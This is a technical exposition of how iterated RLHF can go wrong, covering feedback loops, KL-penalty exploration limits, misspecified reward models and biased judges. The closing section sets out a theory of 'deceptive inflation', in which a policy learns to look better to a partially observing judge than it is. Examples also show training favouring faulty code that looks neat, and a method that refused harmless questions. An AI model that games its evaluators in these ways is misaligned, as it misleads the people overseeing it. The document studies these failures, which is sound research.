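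Suppose, as an invented example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. The model's accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 when patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting treatment. Survival becomes easier to predict because losing treatment makes the patients with bad forecasts do even worse.

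van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that the change in AUC on its own doesn't reveal whether a model has helped or harmed patients. They list eight combinations of three facts: whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Deployment did harm in two of the four cases with a rising AUC, and in two of the four with a falling one.

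Checking calibration would give a warning here. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients with a 40% survival forecast survive. The hospital's model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed anyone's chances.

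However, they consider a single deployment with no refitting, and refitting would remove this warning. Once the hospital refits the model on recent patients, the model predicts 20% for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as nobody treats them. The hospital goes on withholding treatment, and the refitted model is calibrated and stable. The new records include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital could learn what it is missing only from the old records.

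### How much a KL penalty protects

Developers of language models rarely train a policy without a penalty. With a KL penalty, every answer that the reference policy can give keeps some probability, so in principle the judge will eventually evaluate it. The lower that probability can fall, the longer this can take.

Suppose the reward model's scores all lie between m and m + R. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem,

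π(y) / π₀(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The numerator lies between exp(m/β) and exp((m + R)/β). Z is the average of the same quantity over the reference policy's answers, so it lies between the same limits. Dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible Z, and then the largest by the smallest, gives

exp(−R/β) ≤ π(y) / π₀(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove this for rewards between 0 and 1. If the true reward also has a range of at most R, the same limits apply to π*, the best policy under the penalty. The best policy gives an answer at most exp(R/β) times as often as the reference policy does, and the current policy gives it at least exp(−R/β) times as often, so

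π*(y) / π(y) ≤ exp(2R/β)

The coverage coefficient C is an average of this ratio, so it cannot exceed exp(2R/β) either. The table gives the limits for R = 1, a modest range at which the judge prefers the best answer to the worst 73% of the time.

| β | Largest possible rise over the reference policy, exp(R/β) | Limit on π*/π, exp(2R/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 490 million |
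| 0.05 | 490 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

At β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, the limit on the ratio has more than 8,000 digits. PPO usually won't produce a ratio that large, but the limit is too loose to be a useful guarantee.

Actual cases can also come close to the limit. Take R = 1, β = 0.1 and an answer that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 attempts. If the true reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other, the best penalised policy gives it half the time. If the reward model reverses those scores, the best penalised policy under that model gives it about 2 times in a billion. The ratio between these two probabilities is half the limit.

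A large β keeps underrated answers in the data, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. At β = 1 and R = 1, training can't make any answer more than 2.7 times as common as it was, however good it is. To raise an answer from 1% to 50%, a developer has to choose β so that exp(R/β) is at least 50. An error in the reward model could then push the answer down to 0.02%, or two copies in a batch of 10,000, which is enough for the judge to find it within a few rounds. To raise an answer from one in a million to 50%, exp(R/β) must be at least 500,000, and an error could push the answer down to 2 in a trillion. The KL penalty therefore protects answers that the reference policy already gives fairly often, but it does little for the rare answers that would make the largest difference.

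*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem can make a common training method fail even with only two possible answers. The method, online direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution so that β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) serves as the score. In each round, the current policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the developer retrains the policy on all the comparisons so far.

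For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which the policies this procedure produces in its first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds can all fall at least 1/8 short of the best penalised objective. The probability that they all do doesn't shrink as β does. The number of rounds is 6 at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. This happens because the reference policy rarely gives the better answer, so the judge never compares it with the other one.

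### What the theory of greedy sampling claims

Wu and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a developer can train on the fitted reward model without allowing for its uncertainty and still approach the best policy quickly. They call this greedy sampling, but it differs from the greedy policy in the three-answer example because the policy still solves the KL-penalised problem. It therefore still gives every answer some of the time.

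In each round of Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other. The judge compares them, and the developer refits the reward model on every comparison collected so far and solves the penalised problem exactly. They prove that the total regret, measured under the penalty, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A learner stuck on a bad policy would accumulate regret in proportion to the number of rounds, so the theorem rules out staying stuck forever.

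The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, and that the class of reward models contains the true reward. (A second version uses preference probabilities instead of scores, under similar assumptions.) Because the proof relies on the limits on π/π₀ derived above, its regret bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. A single round can add at most 2 to the penalised regret, so at β = 0.1 the bound holds even if the policy is as bad as possible for roughly the first 10,000 rounds, before counting the other factors in the bound.

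The two results are compatible because Xie and colleagues show that training can stay stuck for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, and the guarantee for greedy sampling takes effect only after a number of rounds that is also exponential in 1/β. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their factor is necessary.

Xie and colleagues draw the second answer in each pair from the reference policy, so an underrated answer still turns up among the labelled answers at least half as often as the reference policy gives it, no matter how low its score. At β = 0.1 in the three-answer example, a third of pairs would have C as their second answer, and one round would correct the error. They report that drawing both answers from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β, even when the reference policy covers the good answers well. The drawback of using the reference policy is that half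 of the labelled answers come from an older and usually worse policy. It also wouldn't help in their own two-answer problem, because the reference policy hardly ever gives the better answer either.

Wu and colleagues also compared greedy sampling with methods that explore deliberately, in simulations with six possible answers. Greedy sampling did about as well as the other methods, with slightly more total regret. But the simulations used β = 1, and with rewards between 0 and 1, as the theory assumes, no answer can be more than 7.4 times as rare as it is under the best policy. The simulations could therefore hardly have shown a policy getting stuck.

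### Deliberate optimism

If the policy won't find an underrated answer by chance, the developer can make it search for one. The oldest general method comes from Kumar and Becker, who set out in *A New Family of Optimal Adaptive Controllers for Markov Chains* (1982) to fix the failure that Borkar and Varaiya had found. They start from the observation that the models on which a controller gets stuck all err in the same direction.

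Suppose the estimate has settled on a wrong model. Borkar and Varaiya's result implies that this model correctly predicts what the current policy earns. The current policy is also optimal under the model, so the highest reward achievable under the model equals what the current policy really earns. The truly best policy earns at least that much, so a model on which the estimate gets stuck never overstates the best achievable reward. In the three-answer example, the best achievable reward is 2 under the wrong model and 5 in reality.

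Kumar and Becker's remedy is to add a bonus to the likelihood for models with a high achievable reward. (They worked with costs, so their bonus favours a low achievable cost.) The bonus's weight grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of observations. While the data leave several models tied, the bonus selects the one with the highest achievable reward, and the controller acts on it. If that model is right, the controller earns that reward. If it is wrong, the controller earns less than the model predicted, evidence against the model builds up faster than the bonus, and the estimate shifts to another model. Kumar and Becker proved that the controller's long-run average cost is then as low as if it had known the true parameter from the start.

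The three-answer example shows this. Suppose scores range from 0 to 6 and the judge compares every new answer with B. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can fix B's score at 2.

1. The labels so far cover only B, so the most hopeful model scores both A and C at 6. The policy tries one of them, say A.
2. In 100 comparisons the judge picks B over A about 73 times. A score of 6 for A would have meant about 2 such choices, so refitting brings A down to about 1.
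3. C still has a score of 6, so the policy tries C. The judge picks C over B about 95 times in 100, and C's score settles near 5.
4. No untested answer has a higher score, so the policy keeps giving C.

While trying A, the policy produced 100 answers worth 1 each instead of 2, for a total loss of 100. Each copy of C is worth 3 more than a copy of B, so the policy recovers that loss within 34 answers. If the policy had needed to rule out a thousand bad answers instead of one, and could not generalise from one to the next, it would have lost a thousand times as much.

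Two methods from 2024 adapt this idea to language models. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, credit Kumar and Becker's approach as an inspiration for their method, VPO. In each round the current policy writes two answers, the judge compares them, and the developer fits the reward model by minimising

total log loss − α · J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The policy then trains on the fitted scores as usual.

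With comparison data, adding 100 to every score raises J*(r) by 100 without changing the log loss, so the bonus would reward a meaningless shift. Kumar and Becker didn't face this problem. Cen and colleagues prevent it by requiring the scores to average zero over the answers of a fixed policy, which they call the calibration policy.

Finding J*(r) looks as if it would require training a new policy for every candidate reward model. The exact solution gives a shortcut. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

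β·log Z = r(y) − β·log(π(y) / π₀(y))

for every answer y, and β·log Z is the best achievable value of the penalised objective. Averaging both sides over the calibration policy's answers removes r, because its average there is zero. What remains says that J*(r) is high when the policy gives the calibration policy's answers less often than the reference policy does. A developer can therefore add the bonus by slightly penalising the probability of those answers, which leaves more probability for everything else.

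XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, makes what they describe as a one-line change to online DPO. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. The training loss includes an extra term, α times the sum of log π(y) over the reference policy's answers. Minimising the loss makes those answers less likely unless the judge's choices support them.

Xie and colleagues prove that, with this term, the number of rounds needed depends on coverability and no longer contains a factor of exp(1/β). Coverability measures how well the best single distribution over answers covers the answers that any policy in the class might give. With two possible answers, a distribution that gives each half the time covers both, so coverability is at most 2. On the same problem, online DPO would still need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β if the reference policy rarely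 gave the better answer.

The theorem guarantees less for language models than it appears to, because coverability can be as large as the number of possible texts. It is smaller only if the policies in the class overlap heavily in the texts they produce, and nobody knows how much they overlap for a large neural network. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the new loss, but the extra term makes the loss non-convex, so training may not find it. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to be harder to find as β shrinks, and exploration matters most when β is small. VPO's guarantee covers only reward models that are linear in fixed features, and it still contains a factor exponential in 1/β.

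The measured gains are encouraging but limited. In a proof-of-concept experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched variants of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly fewer comparisons. Cen and colleagues tested VPO on a simulated problem with ten possible answers, averaging over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had less total regret in the long run than ordinary maximum likelihood, but slightly more in the first 100 rounds, when it was trying answers that turned out to be poor. The simulation used β = 1, where ordinary fitting already explores a good deal, so optimism probably helps more at small β than these results show. Cen and colleagues also report that VPO outperformed the baselines on a summarisation task.

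Optimism also carries a risk that these totals don't show. It deliberately overrates untested answers, which is safe only if the judge will see those answers before the developer relies on the policy. When the dataset is fixed, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus so that fitting favours models with a low achievable reward. They report that this pessimistic version avoided over-optimisation on multiple-choice science questions. A developer running iterated RLHF faces both situations, because exploration makes sense in the early rounds but the policy from the last round goes to users without another round of labels to correct it. XPO deals with this by returning the policy with the highest penalised reward from the whole run, as estimated on validation data, instead of the latest one.

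## Reward models too simple to represent the true reward

Even with unlimited labels and exploration that shows the judge every kind of answer, the reward model may be unable to score all the answers correctly at once. The model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward. Refitting a misspecified model gives the best approximation on the current policy's answers, and the policy trained on that approximation can be poor.

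The council-vote summaries again have true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, with a KL weight of 0.5. Suppose they contain zero, one and two figures respectively, the second figure in the last summary is invented, and the reward model can only score a summary at a fixed w per figure. The stable value of w is then 0.44.

| Summary | True reward | Stable score | Share under the stable model | Share under the best penalised policy |
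|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but bare | 0 | 0 | 53% | 29% |
| Correct, with the vote count | 1 | 0.44 | 43% | 71% |
| With an invented figure | −1 | 0.88 | 4% | 0.05% |

The average true reward is 0.39, against 0.71 for the best penalised policy. Raising w would make both the vote count and the invented figure more common. The problem is visible in the labels, since the judge prefers the vote count to the invented figure 88% of the time but the reward model predicts 39%. More labels don't help, though, because with any w above zero the reward model wrongly scores the summary with the invented figure higher.

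### Right about the reward, wrong about the slope

A misspecified reward model can also predict its own induced distribution perfectly. Suppose an answer is described by a single number y, such as its level of detail, and its true reward is 10·exp(−0.3(y − 2)²). The best answer is y = 2, which earns 10. The reward model is a straight line, w·y. The policy always gives the answer that maximises w·y − 0.1·y², which is y = 5w. The 0.1·y² term plays the role of the KL penalty.

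After each round the judge reports the true reward of the policy's answer, and refitting chooses w so that w·y equals it. Nothing changes in the next round if both equations hold at once:

0.2·y² = 10·exp(−0.3(y − 2)²)

The positive solution is y ≈ 3.96, with w ≈ 0.79. The predicted and true rewards there are both 3.14.

The reward model has a performative risk of zero, so it is performatively optimal as well as stable. If w were 0.4, the policy would answer y = 2 and get a true reward of 10, but the reward model would predict only 0.8. A developer who picked the reward model that was most accurate on its own induced distribution would therefore reject w = 0.4, even though it produces the best answer.

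At the stable point, the data determine the reward model's value, but its slope comes from the assumption that reward is a straight line through zero. The reward model's slope is 0.79, so it assigns higher reward to more detail, while the true reward has a slope of −3.70. Training follows the reward model's slope, and only the cost keeps the policy from adding even more detail.

Whether retraining reaches this point depends on the step size. If the developer fully refits the reward model each round, a policy that starts at y = 4 moves to 3.76, then 5.22, 0.43 and 55.5. Near the stable point, each full refit multiplies the distance from it by about −5.7, so the policy overshoots by more each time. If the developer instead makes a small update each round, adding η·y·(true reward − predicted reward) to w, each step near the stable point multiplies the distance by about 1 − 105η, and retraining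 converges if η is below 0.019. The table shows a run with η = 0.005.

| Step | Answer y | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 7.41 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 9.02 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.89 | 9.96 |
| 7 | 3.48 | 2.42 | 5.18 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 3.05 | 3.36 |
| Limit | 3.96 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

The policy passes almost exactly through the best answer and then moves past it. At step 4 the reward model's prediction for the answer is 9.1 too low, so the update raises w, and a higher w pushes y up. From then on the prediction error shrinks to zero while the true reward falls by more than two thirds. A run that starts with a negative w ends at a worse answer, y ≈ −1.33, where the predicted and true rewards are both 0.36.

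### The policy as leader

This example uses the true reward and cost from a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, reduced to one dimension. They describe iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, and the follower is the reward model, which is refitted to the policy's answers.

Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and φ*(θ) for the reward model's parameters after refitting to policy θ. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average score minus its penalty. A leader that anticipates the refit maximises F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

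dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ*/dθ)

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy's answers changes the next reward model and thereby the policy's score. Standard iterated RLHF leaves this term out, and they call the resulting failure "alignment collapse".

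In the one-dimensional example, the usual gradient is w − 0.2·y, which is zero at the stable point. Refitting sets w to the true reward divided by y, and differentiating that gives a steering term equal to the true slope minus w, or about −4.5 at the stable point. The two add up to the true slope minus 0.2·y, which is the gradient of the true reward net of the cost. A policy that followed the full gradient would move back to y ≈ 1.94 and earn 9.99.

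Maximising the refitted reward model's score leads to good answers here because the model's prediction always equals the true reward of the policy's answer. For a policy that gives many answers, the prediction errors average to zero over those answers, provided that the judge supplies numerical ratings, refitting minimises squared error without regularisation, and the reward model includes a free constant. Under these conditions, F is the true penalised objective.

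Comparisons don't provide this guarantee because they leave the average score undetermined. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the leader's objective gives an answer a bonus if training the reward model on that answer would make the model overrate it. Without the guarantee, a policy that looks ahead could in principle gain by manipulating the reward model.

### A proof that retraining can settle on a bad answer

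Proposition D.10 of the same paper extends the one-dimensional result to answers with many dimensions. The reward model is still linear, w·y, but w and y are now vectors, and the penalty is (β/2)·‖y‖². The policy always gives the answer that maximizes the current modeled reward minus this penalty, y = w/β. The reward model then takes one small gradient step on its squared error, possibly with weight decay, which shrinks w slightly.

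The gradient step adds a multiple of y to w. Because y is itself a multiple of w, both keep their initial direction at every step and only their length changes, so the problem is again one-dimensional. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps and a suitable starting point, the length rises steadily to a limit beyond the best answer in that direction.

The final answer therefore loses true reward because it goes too far along its line and because the line misses the ideal answer unless the initial w pointed straight at it. In the paper's simulation, answers have 50 dimensions, only three of which matter, and the initial w points in roughly the right direction, with some random noise. For noise of typical size, the best answer on the line has a true reward of about 6.0 out of 10, and the stable answer about 3.9.

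The loss from the wrong direction is partly due to poor coverage. The policy gives a single answer per round, always on the same line, so the data never include a case where an irrelevant dimension changes by itself. A policy with some random variation would supply that information, even to a linear reward model.

### Ratings and comparisons

The loss from going too far also depends on the kind of feedback. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example the policy's answers vary slightly around y, and the judge compares pairs of them. The true reward falls from 3.39 at y = 3.9 to 3.01 at y = 4, so the judge prefers y = 3.9 in 59% of comparisons between the two. To predict this, the reward model must have a slope of about −3.7, and training the policy on that reward model moves y back towards 2.

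With comparisons of nearby answers, refitting sets w to the true slope, so a stable policy satisfies

true slope = 0.2·y

This is the condition for the best trade-off between true reward and cost. Its only solution is y ≈ 1.94, so the bad stable point disappears even though the reward model is still a straight line.

Gauthier and colleagues extend their theory to comparisons in which the second answer in each pair comes from a fixed reference policy. Suppose the reference answer is always y = 0, which has a true reward of 3.01. Refitting then makes w·y equal to the difference in true reward between the two answers, so the reward model learns the average slope between them. That slope can be positive even where the true reward is falling. The stable answer is y ≈ 3.44, with a true reward of about 5.4. Pairing with the reference policy can bring back answers that the current policy has dropped,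 but here it keeps the reward model from learning the slope at the current answer, which is the one the policy should follow.

A short calculation shows how far the advantage of comparing the policy's own answers extends. Let the reward model score an answer w·n, where n is some fixed feature of the answer, and let the policy be the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem. Differentiating the penalised true reward with respect to w gives

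Cov(n, r* − w·n) / β

where r* is the true reward and the covariance is over the policy's own answers. Fitting w·n to the gaps in true reward by least squares makes this covariance zero. At a stable point, then, no small change in w would improve the policy. Log loss gives nearly the same answer when the gaps are small.

The figure-counting reward model fits this pattern. No other score per figure would produce a noticeably better policy under the penalty than 0.44 does. The regret arises because such a reward model can't produce better policies, such as one that often includes the vote count but almost never an invented figure. In larger problems, a stable point may also be only a local optimum, with a much better policy elsewhere.

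### Simulations with neural networks

Gauthier and colleagues propose to restore the missing gradient term through foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). Computing the term exactly requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss, which is impractical for large models. They use a cheaper approximation. With numerical ratings, it adds to each answer's score

−γ · (predicted reward − true reward) · ‖gradient of the predicted reward‖²

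where the gradient is with respect to the reward model's parameters and γ sets the strength. Overrated answers lose score and underrated answers gain it.

The main simulation uses ten-dimensional answers and a true reward with a single peak of 10. The reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, five new answers receive their true rewards as ratings, and the reward model trains on the 50 most recent answers. Under standard training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, whereas with FPO it reached the peak.

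FPO's success in this simulation is unsurprising because the correction contains the true reward, so the policy trains partly on the quantity the reward model is supposed to estimate. The failure of standard training is more informative, and the paper includes two follow-up experiments on its causes, each with five random seeds.

In the first experiment, a larger reward model with two layers of 256 units largely eliminated the failure, while the policy trained with the original model stayed far from the peak. The second experiment kept the original network size but varied how many past answers the reward model trained on. Keeping 1, 50 or 500 answers did not consistently prevent the failure, but keeping all of them let the policy approach the peak.

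In the second result, the same small network led to a good policy once its training also included the old data, so its small size alone can't have caused the failure. When trained only on recent answers, it probably forgot what it had learned about the regions the policy had left, and a larger network may forget less.

The simulation also doesn't establish that the reward model was stable. Gauthier and colleagues informally describe a failure in which, by the time the reward model corrects one overrated region, the policy has moved to another. The failure in Proposition D.10 is different because the policy stops changing and the prediction error vanishes, apart from a small effect of weight decay. Of their results, only the proposition shows a reward model that refitting would leave unchanged while the policy remains bad.

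The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy has exactly one best-fitting reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked the convexity assumption at 81 points during a training run, and it failed at every one because the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. The formula for the exact steering term therefore did not strictly apply. The policy gradients from that formula and from the approximation that takes less compute pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This shows that the approximation follows the formula, but not that either one predicts how the reward model would change if it were retrained.

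### The language-model test

The true reward is not available in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also designed a version of FPO that estimates the reward model's error from its last update. They call this the lookahead correction. If the update lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated. Once the reward model stops changing, the estimated error is zero for every answer, so there is no correction. Lookahead FPO may steer training away from a bad stable point, but it can't move a policy that is already at one.

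They tested both versions on Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. A frozen copy of the original model was the judge and preferred answers to which it gave a higher probability per token. The reward model was a pretrained network, and only its last layer, a linear function of fixed features, was trained. A larger language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the final policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

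| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the judge's preferences vs. standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first comparison is uneven because that version of FPO used the judge's preferences on all eight candidates when choosing an answer, while standard training used them only to update the reward model on the answer already chosen. Some of FPO's advantage may come from this extra information about the judge. Some may also come from caution, since in several of the published examples it declined to answer harmless questions, such as how much of the brain people use.

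Lookahead FPO had no such advantage, so its result is the better test of the theory, but that result is weak. Its win rate is 52.5%, counting ties as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so the p-value reflects variation between questions but not between training runs.

The judge used in training did not assess truthfulness, so the test measures a side effect of matching the judge more closely. The test also compares the trained policies only with one another, not with the starting model, so the results can't show that standard training made the answers worse. Training only a linear last layer makes the reward model's loss convex, which suits the theory, but developers usually train much more of the reward model.

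### The same problem in economics

The economics paper *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for players whose models of the world may be wrong. Each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the resulting data as well as the player's model allows. The paper measures fit by KL divergence, as log loss does implicitly.

In a typical self-confirming equilibrium, such as that of the firm that never enters a market, the player could have a correct model and simply lack data. A player in a Berk–Nash equilibrium may not include the truth among the possibilities they consider, so even unlimited data on every action might not correct them. Esponda and Pouzo show that Nash and self-confirming equilibria are the special cases in which the players' models are correctly specified.

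*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) includes an example with the same structure as the one-dimensional case. A worker's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. The worker overestimates their ability, never revises that belief, and learns the return from experience. For illustration, suppose the true ability is 1, the believed ability is 3, the true return is 2, and the cost of effort is half its square. The worker settles on an effort of 1 and believes the return is 1. They expect an output of (3 + 1) × 1 = 4 and on average get (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. Their forecast is right, but they work too little because they underestimate how much extra effort would add to output. The best effort is 2, which would raise their output minus cost from 3.5 to 4.

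In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, the agent's choice never settles. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the range of heights and slopes it considers excludes the true line. After the monopolist has charged the low price for a long time, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price. That would bring in revenue of 100, compared with 68 at the low price, so the monopolist switches. Data from the high price then make the low price look better, and the monopolist switches back. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges the high price one time in 36. Esponda and Pouzo interpret this as a long-run frequency of alternating prices, but whether the frequency converges to it is a separate question.

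*Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) contains the closest match to repeated refitting. Each generation of agents fits its model to the data that the previous generation's actions produced, then acts optimally according to the fitted model. When all agents share one model, the steady states are Berk–Nash equilibria. A stable reward model and its policy resemble such an equilibrium, with the reward model as the belief and the policy as the best response.

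### Reweighting old comparisons

Misspecification also explains when importance weighting helps. The method reweights old comparisons to resemble pairs from the current policy. If the class of reward models contains the true reward, training on unlimited labels produces the same score gaps with or without the weights.

A misspecified reward model has a different best fit for each distribution. For the model that counts figures, the best score per figure is 0.75 on the reference policy's pairs, where the invented figure is rare, but 0.44 on the stable policy's pairs. Under the KL penalty, the policy trained on the first score has an objective of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the stable policy and 0.48 for the best possible policy. Reweighting can therefore reduce the loss, but it can't produce a policy the reward model can't express.

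The clearest demonstration in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a reward model with only four hidden units and a true reward with many peaks. Standard training stalled, but repeated reweighting brought the policy close to the best answer in three stages.

The language-model experiments are harder to interpret. To limit noise, the paper raises the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 3,700 into 1.008. The method also measures the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison on summarisation, judged by a larger reward model, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6% against reference summaries. Changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain may therefore come from letting the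 policy move further from the original, and a smaller part from a better-fitting reward model.

In the one-dimensional example with ratings, even perfect reweighting would lead to the same stable answer at y ≈ 3.96.

### Larger reward models

Developers can respond to this problem by using a bigger reward model. A neural network doesn't have to score summaries by counting figures, and with enough capacity it can approximate any continuous reward that depends on its inputs. The simulation with 256 units per layer supports this approach. Wolf and colleagues also varied the reward model's size in their simulations of iterated RLHF. If misspecification were the only problem, it should shrink as reward models grow.

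However, a more flexible reward model has more ways to fit the same data. If the reward model in the one-dimensional example could be any smooth curve, it could represent the true reward. But a policy that only answers y = 3.96 would give the developer a single rating of 3.14. A curve that rises at that point would fit as well as one that falls, so the old straight line would still be stable. The problem would then be coverage, because the extra flexibility would help only if the labels included nearby answers.

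Making a reward model larger also doesn't supply missing information. A reward model that sees only a summary, without the article, can't distinguish a correct vote count from an invented one. Similarly, one that scores code without running it can't detect errors that only show up at run time. With the right inputs and enough labels, a larger reward model can reproduce the judge's preferences more closely, including any preference for answers that are worse by the designers' standard.

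## Judges whose preferences differ from true quality

A reward model can predict the judge correctly on every pair of answers and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a user asks for a short program, and the assistant can give either a plain, correct one or one that prints neater output but crashes on some inputs. The neater output adds 1 to the answer's true quality and the crashes subtract 3, but the judge never tries the inputs that cause them. The KL weight is 0.5.

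| | Plain and correct | Neat but faulty |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −2 |
| Reward as the judge sees it | 0 | 1 |
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% |
| Policy trained on the judge's labels | 12% | 88% |
| Best penalised policy | 98% | 2% |

The judge picks the faulty program 73% of the time, while a judge who knew about the crashes would pick it 12% of the time. Training raises the average reward perceived by the judge from 0.5 to 0.88 but lowers the true average from −1 to −1.76, so the trained policy is worse than the reference policy.

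The earlier proof that a stable reward model matches the true reward assumed that the judge's choices follow the true reward. If they follow some other reward r_J, the same steps show that a stable reward model matches r_J, up to a constant for each prompt. Write b(y) = r_J(y) − r*(y) for the judge's bias on answer y. Without a KL penalty, the regret decomposition then gives

regret ≤ E_π[b] − E_π*[b]

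The right-hand side is the judge's average bias on the policy's answers minus the average bias on the better policy's answers, so a judge who overrates everything equally does no harm. In the example, the unpenalised policy always gives the faulty program, so the bound is 3 − 0 = 3. The actual regret is 2, because the judge also rates the faulty program 1 higher than the correct one, and the bound omits that term. Neither the number of labels nor the size of the reward model appears in the bound.

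Refitting can even make the policy worse. If the first reward model did not reflect the judge's preference for neat output and scored both programs at 0, the policy would have kept producing the faulty program 50% of the time. Refitting would correct the model's error about the judge and raise that share to 88%.

### Random error and bias

Judges also make mistakes that don't depend on the answers, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose a judge who knows about the crashes picks at random in 10% of comparisons. The correct program then wins 84% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 2 to 1.68. The policy gives the faulty program 3% of the time instead of 2%. With enough labels, the reward model still ranks the two programs correctly, and a developer who knows how often the judge picks at random can also recover the original gap.

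Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built this correction into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance of a random response, since human raters sometimes err even when the difference in reward is extreme. On most of the Atari games in their experiments, human labels worked about as well as the same number of error-free synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates may explain the gap.

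More labels don't reduce bias. With five labels from the judge who misses the crashes, the correct program wins a majority about one time in eight, by luck, but with 101 labels it almost never does.

Many real mistakes fall between these cases, because a judge may notice a fault in some comparisons and miss it in others. If the judge notices the crashes at least 38% of the time, the correct program wins most comparisons and gets the higher score. Below that rate, the errors no longer cancel and the crashing program scores higher, even if each error looks isolated.

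A judge's bias can also improve the policy. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, although the game's score didn't. The policy trained on the human labels outperformed one trained by a similar method on the score. The score-trained policy rarely discovered by chance how to pass a car.

### What the judge can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a theory of the bias that arises when the judge sees only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happens during a task, G(s) its total true reward, and o the part the judge observes. The judge forms a belief about s from o and gives the task a rating, G_obs(s), equal to the average of G under that belief. If the same events always produce the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons standard RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant,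 so it trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks to the judge.

Write J for a policy's average true reward and J_obs for its average rating. The judge's overestimate of a task is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimate is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures relative to the truly best policy:

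- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimate is higher, and so is J_obs.
- Overjustification: the average underestimate is lower, but so is J. The policy gives up true reward to make its good work visible.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the policy that looks best to the judge is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. For any policy, the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals J_obs − J, the policy's apparent quality minus its true quality. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger (deceptive inflation), its average underestimate smaller (overjustification), or both.

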